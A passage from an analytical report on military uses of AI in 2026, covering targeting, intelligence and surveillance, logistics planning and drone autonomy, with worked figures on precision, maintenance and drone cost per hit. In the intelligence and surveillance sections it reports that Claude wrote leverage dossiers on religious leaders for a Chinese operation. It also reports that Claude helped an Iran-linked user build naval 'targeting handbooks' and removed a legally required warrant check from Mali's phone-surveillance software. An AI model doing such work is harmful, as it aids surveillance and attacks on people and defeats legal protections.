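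Faster targeting has also not produced victory. Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But in June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper was telling the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Yet O'Connor reports that in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz.

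Feldstein argues that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can find the next target, but a president cannot use it to determine whether destroying that target will make Iran's government give in. If useful targets are limited, attacking twice as fast mainly means running out of them in half the time.

AI did not cause that mistake, since American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI. A campaign with slower targeting would probably have ended no better. The Iran war therefore does little to show that Maven is useless, but it is good evidence that a shortage of targets was not what kept the United States from winning.

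Speed could matter more in a war with China, where both sides would be hunting ships and missile launchers. A launcher may move within the hour, and a ship can be far away by the time analysts agree on what it is, while a fixed headquarters will still be there the next day. The faster side might destroy the other's weapons before they fired. This is the best military argument for a system like Maven, but a long list of strikes on Iran does little to test it unless the Pentagon reveals how many of the targets were moving.

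Some safeguards would reduce that speed very little. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. One such feature could flag any fixed target whose latest confirmed image is older than a set limit, or whose records conflict, and hold it until a person has reviewed it. An extra hour would have made no military difference for a site like the school in Minab, which had been outside the base's wall for nearly a decade.

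## Intelligence: sorting images, intercepts and reports by machine

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the Pentagon and the rest of the US government. Its analysts look for changes such as a new building at a missile base or a ship that has left port. Its director, Bredenkamp (2026), told a House subcommittee in April that the agency's work also goes to emergency services and allies.

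Sensors collect far more than analysts can examine. Before Project Maven, analysts watching American drone video sometimes got through as little as 4% of it, according to an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson in techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson*. At that rate, watching all of it would have required 25 times as many analysts.

Images that nobody examines are of little use, so AI could help governments get more from the sensors they already own. Another motive is to stay ahead of rivals. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has said the country must use AI to keep its intelligence advantage in space (NRO, 2026).

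### From image to alert

A detection model learns from images in which people have marked the objects of interest. Software cuts each new image into small squares, called tiles, and the model scores each tile for how likely it is to contain, for example, a missile launcher. Tiles that score above a chosen threshold go to an analyst as alerts. Software can also compare an image with older ones of the same place and flag what has changed. NGA's former director, Whitworth, said in *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth* that the agency also uses AI to help decide where satellites should look next.

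Language models do similar work on intercepts and reports. Once another program has transcribed a recorded call, a language model can translate it, summarise it and pick out names and places. Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts that the company linked to a Chinese intelligence operation against religious leaders, including Catholic cardinals and the leadership of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. One operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages, then wrote Chinese dossiers covering each person's scandals and anything else the state could use as leverage. Anthropic judged that Claude's work replaced a team of analysts.

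Machine errors are harder to catch in text summaries than in image alerts. An analyst who doubts an alert can check that part of the image, but a summary that leaves out the word "allegedly" still reads well, so a busy reader has no reason to open the original.

NGA's public figures are incomplete. Its detection programme is also called Maven, but Breaking Defense notes that it is separate from Palantir's Maven Smart System, so that system's 100,000 users are not NGA's. The latest public count for NGA Maven appears to be 20,000 active users in May 2025, working through more than 35 military software tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). There seems to be no public total for machine-made products. The closest figure is a nearly eightfold rise in "key publication rates" over three years, reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth,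 2025), but that is not a count of what machines produced.

By mid-2025 machine-made products were common enough for the agency to label them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label is used to tell commanders, the defence secretary and the president that no person has touched what they are reading. A year later Bredenkamp promised that people would remain involved in "decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). The two policies are compatible if the unchecked products are simple ones, such as a list of ships in a harbour. But a reader in a hurry has to decide how far to trust the list, and usually knows less about images than the analyst who would have checked it.

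### Precision and recall

Judging a detection model requires both its *recall*, the share of real objects it finds, and its *precision*, the share of its alerts that are right.

Suppose that an agency has 1,000,000 tiles, of which 100 show a launcher. Its model finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles:

| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
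| Not flagged | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |

Recall is 95%, but precision is only about 9% (95 ÷ 1,095). The model rarely flags an empty tile, but there are so many empty tiles that false alerts outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one.

The time saved is still large. An analyst who glanced at every tile for ten seconds would need about 2,800 hours. Studying each of the 1,095 alerts for five minutes would take 91 hours, about 97% less. This fits the agency's stated aims. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes an NGA official, Markham, who wants some information to reach analysts in minutes instead of hours.

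The analysts still have to reject about 1,000 false alerts without getting so used to it that they dismiss a real one. They must also work out what a real launcher is doing there, which the model cannot determine. NGA is changing its hiring and training to suit this work. Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reports that AI and data management are becoming core expectations for the agency's staff.

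The five missed launchers are a harder problem because nobody checks the tiles the model didn't flag. If the agency checked 10,000 of those tiles at random, it would have about a 19 in 20 chance of finding no launcher, and might wrongly conclude that the model had missed nothing. It can lower the model's threshold to miss fewer launchers, but this also produces more false alerts. If that raised recall to 99% and the false-alert rate to 1%, analysts would face about 10,100 alerts to find four more launchers.

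A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead. The model in this example is right about 99.90% of tiles, but a model that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has improved models to "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This claim means little without precision and recall for a particular object in particular terrain. The agency has begun to accredit models using formal criteria and a standard information card for each. As of May 2025, it had approved two, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in Year of AI, Whitworth says*.

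### Mobile missiles and submarines

The largest strategic claim for AI in intelligence is that it could help a state find its rivals' nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Missiles in fixed silos have known locations, so Russia, China and North Korea also put some on trucks, and the larger nuclear powers keep others on submarines. These mobile weapons would survive an attack mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are.

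In a 2017 article, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computing were making concealment much less reliable. AI strengthens their argument because it could search all the images of a country's roads every day and combine them with intercepted radio signals and other clues.

If a state believed it could destroy a rival's whole arsenal, it might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The rival, fearing this, might scatter its weapons, give local commanders authority to fire them, or plan to launch as soon as its radars showed an attack. Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely, even if no machine is involved in the decision to launch. The rival might also build more weapons, even without proof that its forces are exposed. Outsiders cannot measure what share of China's weapons a secret American model would find, so a cautious planner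 in Beijing would have to assume it was high.

Sceptics answer that finding most of the weapons is not enough. The table shows the chance that *no* launcher survives an attack, if the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one:

| Launchers | 95% chance for each | 99% chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers will probably still miss at least one, which could destroy a city. A small arsenal like North Korea's is in much more danger than a large one.

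A launcher can also move. In the half-hour that a long-range missile takes to arrive, a truck driving at 30 miles an hour could reach any point within 15 miles, an area of about 700 square miles, although roads would limit where it could go. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew some 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors are far better now, but the decoys that misled pilots in that war could also mislead a model. If the enemy in the earlier example put out 500 decoys, and neither the model nor analysts could tell them from real launchers, only one in six of the remaining candidates would be real. Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that the side in hiding can also use AI to deceive the side that is searching.

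Submarines are even harder to find. Radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. A model may pick out a faint signal that people would miss, and the PLA has asked companies for algorithms that recognise submarines from sonar data. But a model cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor, and developers have few recordings of an enemy's newest submarines to train it on.

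The sceptics have the better case on submarines and large arsenals. Their argument is weaker for a small nuclear power, or in a crisis where a leader already expects nuclear war and would rather face five surviving missiles than a hundred. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) raises the possibility that future models will do original research on sensing in space and undersea. Such research could matter more than faster sorting does, but there is no public evidence that models have done it.

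### The Iran-linked use of Claude

States without spy satellites already have access to much of this capability. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a user linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. Experts told CBS News that such targeting had become much easier (*AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, 2026). American planners were using Claude in the same war.

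With Claude's help, the user wrote a program that gathered public information into "targeting handbooks". Anthropic lists their contents:

- the names of American personnel, taken from captions on public military photographs;
- identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast by radio;
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images;
- a list of public websites that revealed naval movements.

The user also had Claude catalogue known flaws in satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls of the kinds found on ships. None of this information was secret, but Claude saved the user the work of collecting and sorting it. NGA wants AI to do the same kind of work. The task did not require Anthropic's best models, as the company found no use of Fable or Mythos in this case.

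It is unclear whether Iran used the material in any military operation, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). Iranian forces had twice fired ballistic missiles at an American warship in the days before the disclosure, and US officials called some of the attacks "close calls", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 9, 2026* (2026). No public evidence connects those attacks to the handbooks. A missile crew needs to know where a ship is now, and a warship can switch off its transponder, so a handbook compiled from old public data would have been more useful for planning than for aiming missiles.

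Anthropic banned the account and shared what it knew with the authorities, but a ban works only on a model that the company controls. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, was running a model on a private network alongside Claude. The user was building software to plan attacks on air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario.

Tests by Anthropic suggest that such a substitute would be adequate for many tasks. Its researchers asked models to work out where people lived from a week of their old Twitter posts. The typical error was 20 kilometres for Mythos Preview and 26 for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. The gap was wider when the models located photographs, with typical errors of 37 and 385 kilometres, though Kimi K3 still placed about one photograph in six within a kilometre. Anthropic has an interest in these results, since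 it uses them to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But if they are right, a lead in models is short-lived in intelligence work, as it is in hacking, and a state gains a more lasting advantage from satellites, intercepts and other data that rivals cannot get.

### Surveillance at home

A state can use the same tools to find foreign officers and to find protesters. Anthropic argues that the expense of having analysts study everyone has protected people more than secrecy has, since plenty of revealing data is for sale or free online. In its test of linking one person's accounts across several platforms, a typical case contained 37,000 words of simulated posts. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read them, while Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes. For 10,000 people, the reading alone would occupy 12 analysts for a year, but a hundred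 copies of the model would finish the full assessments in less than a day.

False alerts also matter more when the subjects are people. If each tile in the earlier example were a person, the same model would flag about 1,000 innocent people to find 95 suspects. An analyst can discard a picture of an empty field without affecting anyone, but has to look into an innocent person's life to clear them.

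American law does set limits. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone-location records from a phone company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people inside the country for intelligence. But since 2008 Congress has let the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including those they exchange with Americans.

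These laws govern how agencies collect data much more than how they analyse it. They also leave a large gap for data that agencies buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone-location data from brokers and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this. Its staff had received permission to search the American part of that data only five times in two and a half years. AI removes one practical reason for such restraint, the shortage of people to do the searching. Trump's Memorandum 11 forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance, but this ban does not cover surveillance the law allows.

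A rule about "mass surveillance" is also difficult to write because nobody agrees on what the term covers. Scientific American offers the charitable explanation that AI has made surveillance impossible to define. It also quotes the scholar Peter Asaro, who suspects that officials talk of a grey area because they want to carry out mass surveillance without admitting it.

Legal limits on surveillance may have little effect once the software exists, as a case in Mali shows. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but at the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the program that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not affect the system, which runs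 on the service's own computers with a local model.

In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Such a rule would do little to reduce the advantage the military seeks from AI, because it would not apply to pictures of missile bases abroad.

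## Logistics: planning, transport and repair

Military logistics means moving people and supplies to where a force needs them and keeping its equipment working. AI meets fewer moral objections here than in targeting or surveillance, because a mistake usually causes a late delivery or an unnecessary repair. It may also save soldiers' lives if it improves maintenance. Improper maintenance contributed to 49% of serious accidents in US Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles from 2010 to 2019, according to *Military Readiness* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

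The Pentagon was spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapons at the time of GAO's report. Saving 3% of that would free about $2.7 billion a year, more than the Pentagon requested for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network together in 2027. An army also benefits from better maintenance even if its rival's maintenance improves just as much. But logistics tools can also support attacks, because the same software can schedule deliveries of food or bombs, and an army that deploys faster gives its neighbours less warning.

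Logistics gets less attention than targeting partly because its successes, such as preventing a gearbox failure, are hard to see. They are also hard to measure, and very little evidence supports the most famous claim about them.

### DART and the thirty-year claim

A plan to move an army is a long list of units and cargo, with a starting point, destination and required arrival date for each. Planners must fit everything on the list to the available ships, aircraft and ports, and one change can delay many other items. In the 1991 Gulf War, DART (the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) let American planners change the list and quickly check whether everything could still arrive on time.

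The US Commerce Department wrote in its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) that DART alone had "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. The assessment's summary gives no source or calculation for this claim. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the department but dropped the word "reportedly" and widened the claim from DARPA's spending to "all US government investment" in AI research. Later accounts added that DART had supposedly recovered the money by 1995.

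Both had reasons to like the story, since Commerce officials were warning that cuts in defence research would weaken the American AI industry, and Tate was introducing papers from the $66 million programme that had produced DART. AAAI, a society of AI researchers, wrote *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994) to help DARPA set its research agenda. The report makes the much more defensible claim that earlier AI research made "major contributions" to DART.

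The Pentagon was spending about $125 million a year on AI research by the early 1990s, so DARPA's bill for 30 years might have been roughly $1 billion. If a planner cost $100,000 a year, DART would have had to save 10,000 years of planners' work to recover that much from their time alone. Nearly all of the savings would therefore have had to come from hiring fewer ships and flying fewer aircraft. That is conceivable in such a large movement, but American forces had been travelling to the Gulf since August 1990, months before DART was ready.

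The Commerce Department says that AALPS, a program that arranges cargo so that an aircraft stays balanced, cut the time needed to prepare or change a load plan from about a week to about an hour.

### Forecasting failures

Mechanics traditionally repair a machine after it breaks or service it on a fixed schedule. They might replace a tyre every three years, however worn it is. Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when its condition suggests that a part will soon fail.

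Sensors record signs of wear such as vibration and temperature. Engineers compare these records with past repairs to find patterns that came before failures. A model checks each machine's latest readings against those patterns and estimates how likely a part is to fail within, say, the next 20 flight hours. If the estimate passes a threshold, mechanics get an alert. On one Apache attack helicopter, sensors detected a faulty gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. A simple limit on vibration is sometimes enough, without AI.

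Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft, of which 60 are ready to fly on an average day. If better maintenance raises availability from 60% to 66%, it has six more aircraft ready to fly without buying any. At 60% availability, it would have to buy ten aircraft to have six more ready. At an assumed $80 million each, those ten would cost $800 million.

The Marine Corps reported a gain of about this size to GAO. After 18 months of predictive maintenance, the availability of its amphibious assault vehicles had risen by 6% and maintenance hours had fallen by 69%. It is unclear whether the 6% means percentage points or 6% of the previous level. If it means the latter, the same improvement in the example would raise availability from 60% to 63.6%, which is fewer than four extra aircraft.

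Other reported savings are harder to interpret. The Air Force said it had avoided 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft and saved $1.2 million. That is more than $14,000 an hour, so the figure must include much more than mechanics' wages. Army officials were confident that their forecasts worked but lacked enough historical data to show that the forecasts had caused the improvements.

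The services have also been slow to use the forecasts. The Pentagon first told them in 2002 to adopt predictive maintenance. Twenty years later, they had not fully adopted it on any of the weapon systems that GAO reviewed, and they were not regularly replacing parts based on forecasts.

By January 2026, GAO had confirmed that the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had each put somebody in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the seven unfinished recommendations concern measuring or monitoring the results, and only the Navy had completed both tasks. The Army expected it might develop its measures in 2027. This record is disappointing because results should be easier to measure in maintenance, where a part either fails or doesn't, than in most military work.

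### Bad records, false alarms and spare parts

Forecasts depend on records that people may have reasons to distort. Army officials say pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements. If a pilot logs two hours for every flight of 1.6 hours, a part due for service every 200 hours will be serviced after 160 hours of actual flight.

False alarms waste mechanics' time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gearboxes, ten of which will fail next month. A model correctly flags nine of them but also flags 2% of the healthy ones, about 20. Mechanics have to inspect 29 gearboxes to find nine faults. At ten hours each, the inspections take 290 hours. That work is worthwhile if a failure could destroy a helicopter but hard to justify if it would only strand a truck near its base.

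Mechanics who see too many false alarms may stop responding to them. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance on a ship, the destroyer USS *Mason*, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because the algorithms were wrong. Engineers then corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, and in a second trial the sailors responded to alerts more often.

A unit that cuts its maintenance hours can also lose staff, because the services use those hours to decide how many mechanics it needs. An Army unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by changing its servicing schedule, and the Army had to exempt it from personnel cuts so that its mechanics could do other work. Without such exemptions, units would have good reason to hide their savings. A better AI model would not solve this organisational problem, which is the kind that Horowitz and Ding emphasise.

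Replacing parts before they break can also use them up faster. If a part would have lasted 1,000 hours and mechanics replace it at 900, the fleet needs 11% more of them. The Air Force chose components of its KC-135 refuelling aircraft for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares, but after three years it had none left. Elsewhere, forecasts have reduced demand by ending needless replacements. However, a new spare can take years to arrive, and an alert is of little use without one.

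### Planning with AI agents

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies, hired Scale AI to lead a planning project called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that Scale AI would work with Anduril and Microsoft, and that the project would start with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) says the software's purposes include allocating resources across a theatre of war.

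In such a system, one AI agent might read an order and list what has to arrive, where and when. Another would look up the available ships, fuel and ports. Others would draft several plans and run each through a simulation, so staff could compare the results, change an assumption and try again. The greatest benefit may be in gathering the data, which can take hundreds of hours on the Pentagon's old computers, as The Maritime Executive's *Indo Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* (2025) notes.

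People have overstated Thunderforge's best-known result, a 36% gain in speed, much as they did the claim about DART. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising Breaking Defense, describes a test in which teams using AI completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, in which a staff works out what its orders require. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, applies the figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole. If mission analysis takes a quarter of total planning time, a 36% reduction in that stage would save only about 9% of the total.

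The control groups make this better evidence than most claims about military AI, although neither page gives the name of the organisation that ran the test or the number of teams that took part. A separate experiment in Small Wars Journal (2026) compared 14 students working by hand with two who had built AI agents for the same task. With only one small team using AI, the effect of the software is difficult to separate from the skill of the two students.

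The Indo-Pacific Command also planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. An exercise like this could show whether plans made faster are also better, but the results do not appear to have been published.

Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, used AI in the war with Iran. It seated data scientists beside its operations staff and gave them 24 hours to produce a first version of each tool. The command's chief AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, said they built about 33 apps in two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One app summarized the previous day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds, a task that Samuelson said had previously taken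 four or five people hours.

If "hours" means three hours, the summary saved about 14 hours of staff work a day. This is useful, but knowing sooner that a shipment is late does not make it arrive on time. The number of apps is also a poor measure of success, since only some are still in use. All the apps ran on Maven, the system American forces were using to choose targets, so even an agency that only moves cargo now depends on the same supplier.

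### Supply under attack

Logistics is contested when an enemy can attack the ships, ports, roads and computers that a force needs for its supplies. A plan that is efficient in peacetime may then be the wrong one.

Suppose a force needs 10,000 tonnes of supplies on an island within ten days. One plan uses a large port that can unload 1,500 tonnes a day, and another uses three small ports that can each unload 400. The large port finishes in less than seven days and the small ones in just over eight, so software that optimizes for speed will choose the large port. If the enemy destroys that port after two days, only 3,000 tonnes will have arrived. If it instead destroys one of the small ports, also after two days, the other two can bring the ten-day total to 8,800 tonnes. AI agents could compare thousands of such cases, but planners have to tell them which attacks to consider.

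An enemy can also tamper with the data that planners use. Maven's data include signals from ship trackers, and ships can broadcast false positions. A planner who believes a tanker is 300 miles closer than it is may promise fuel almost a day too early. An intruder in a supply database might do more harm by changing a few quantities than by deleting everything, because staff would notice the deletion at once. Staff could catch some of these changes by counting a random sample of the actual stocks.

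*Media Monitor* lists two other risks, automation bias and model drift. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Drift occurs when conditions no longer match those in a model's training data. For example, engines in a dusty desert may wear out faster than a model trained on peacetime records predicts.

Ships need to be able to analyse their own sensor readings because communications with shore may fail. The Navy increased some readings from once an hour to once a second, although its ships had limited capacity to send data ashore, and jamming would reduce that capacity further.

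The war with Iran also involved limits that no planning tool could remove, such as closed airspace and the danger to tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Transportation Command built an AI tool to summarise diplomatic cables, including those about restrictions on bases and overflight. Planners could use it to learn that a government had closed its airspace, but aircraft still had to fly around that country.

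Munitions were another limit, because the military had to replace what it had fired. The White House's June request for extra munitions money suggests that officials were worried about stocks and production as well as the speed of planning. It does not show how close American forces came to running out of any particular weapon.

A force that has 3,000 missiles, fires 100 a day and receives 50 new ones a month will run out in about 30 days. If excellent software keeps 5% of the missiles from being wasted or sent to the wrong place, the force can fight for another day and a half. At 50 a month, the factory will need five years to replace the original 3,000. Software can help commanders decide which units should get the last missiles, but only more production can shorten those five years.

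## Autonomy: cheap drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

A force that runs short of expensive missiles can try to fight with cheaper weapons. Ukrainian companies made about 2 million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring cheap drones and robots into the American military much faster. The Pentagon wants about $50 billion for them.

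An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most drones in Ukraine don't appear to meet that definition. They have one or two autonomous functions, such as following a target the pilot has chosen.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

Jamming is the more urgent reason. An FPV drone depends on its radio link and is most likely to lose it while diving at the target, when hills and buildings come between the drone and its pilot and the target may carry its own jammer.

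The Kyiv Independent describes the usual remedy, called last-mile targeting. While the video still works, the pilot clicks on an on-screen object, such as a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher. The software tracks that object and steers the drone towards it even after the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs roughly $70 for FPV drones.

The other reason for autonomy is that it lets a few people run many machines, which matters to Ukraine because Russia has far more soldiers. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take its people out of direct combat. Eventually, the military wants them only to decide what to attack.

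Last-mile targeting can save labour by reducing misses, although one pilot still can't fly several drones because each needs steering for most of the journey. If each flight takes a pilot 30 minutes, a hit takes 200 minutes of flying on average when 15% of flights succeed, and 40 minutes when 75% do. Pilots also need less practice. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

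### What happened in Ukraine

The best published hit rates also come from CSIS. About 10 to 20% of drone attacks succeeded without autonomous navigation, and about 70 to 80% succeeded with it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but she cites no controlled trial. Manufacturers have products to sell, and units may have given the new drones to their best pilots or used them against easier targets. The standard for success was also fairly loose, since Ukrainian forces expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

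The Ukrainian military's purchases are better evidence that guidance works. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the year's production. Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Trench Art reports that guidance spread widely among FPV drones that year and among longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026. In September a defence source told Janes, a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance.

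A military at war probably wouldn't keep paying for a feature that didn't help, but its purchases don't show that the hit rate is 75%. A Russian Telegram channel put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, but a single channel is weak evidence.

Breaking Defense calculated that guiding a million drones this way would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks much too high. If Ukraine flew 2 million drones a year, half with a 15% hit rate and half with 75%, it would make 900,000 hits instead of about 300,000, which is a threefold increase.

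Some early users were less impressed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks, and a drone operator called the targeting raw. An industry figure thought fibre-optic drones worked better. These trail a thin cable that jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps full control until the end. But the cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. Autonomy is therefore one of several answers to jamming, and is most useful at distances where a cable is impractical.

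There is less evidence that a few people can run many drones. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack succeeded and kept soldiers out of danger. But people were steering the machines remotely, so the attack may not have required fewer people. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, were still limited to small experiments when CSIS studied them.

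### The cost exchange

The cost exchange compares what an attacker spends with what the defender loses or must spend to stop the attack. A drone that hits with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average to score a hit, so the cost per hit is the unit price divided by the hit rate. A $500 drone costs $3,333 per hit at 15% and $667 at 75%, before the price of the guidance. The table adds the $70 module to the guided drones:

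| | Hit rate | Price per drone | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 10% | $500 | 10.0 | $5,000 |
| Unguided | 15% | $500 | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Unguided | 20% | $500 | 5.0 | $2,500 |
| Guided | 70% | $570 | 1.4 | $814 |
| Guided | 75% | $570 | 1.3 | $760 |
| Guided | 80% | $570 | 1.3 | $713 |

Even the smallest improvement in these ranges, from 20% to 70%, cuts the cost per hit by two-thirds. For a drone that starts at 15%, the module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate to just over 17%. The case for cheap guidance therefore holds even if the people Bondar interviewed exaggerated a great deal.

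Even if a $3 million tank takes ten hits to destroy, the attacker spends only $7,600 on guided drones.

Defences raise the attacker's cost per hit. If the defender fires a $3,000 interceptor at every guided drone and stops half of them, that cost doubles to $1,520. The defender spends $8,000 on interceptors for each hit prevented, because a quarter of the drones would have missed anyway and half of the interceptors fail. The defender spends five times as much per drone as the attacker, but this is worthwhile if each hit would have destroyed a $50,000 truck.

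### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon's interest in cheap drones predates most of this evidence. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous vehicles within two years. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that she wanted platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" to keep pace with China. News reports in 2025 suggested that Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline instead of thousands, though there appears to be no full public count. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over the work.

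Around the start of July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to the top of the department (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). Three months later he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A combatant command normally directs forces that the Army, Navy and other services have recruited, trained and equipped. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities" too, which would presumably let it buy drones and train people itself. Each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

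Hegseth attributed Ukraine's success to its ability to adapt rather than to any one type of drone. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants troops, engineers and companies to redesign equipment together in quick cycles, with more of the money and decisions close to front-line units. He is also creating career paths for autonomy specialists.

A separate command could protect drone programs from officers who have built their careers on jets and ships, as British admirals had built theirs on battleships. It could also encourage the rest of the military to treat drones as somebody else's job.

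A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Its leaders issued a memo on 30 November with the first deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The idea has some support in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended a similar robotics command in June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

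### The $50 billion

In October Hegseth said he wanted $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). By early December Congress appeared to have granted none of it. The Senate appropriators' draft leaves roughly $13 billion for smaller items, which would cover only about a quarter of that amount even if all of it went to drones.

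In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider how many "exquisite" weapons, meaning expensive and highly capable ones, it was willing to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones. He compared this to balancing any budget but did not name a weapon to cut (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

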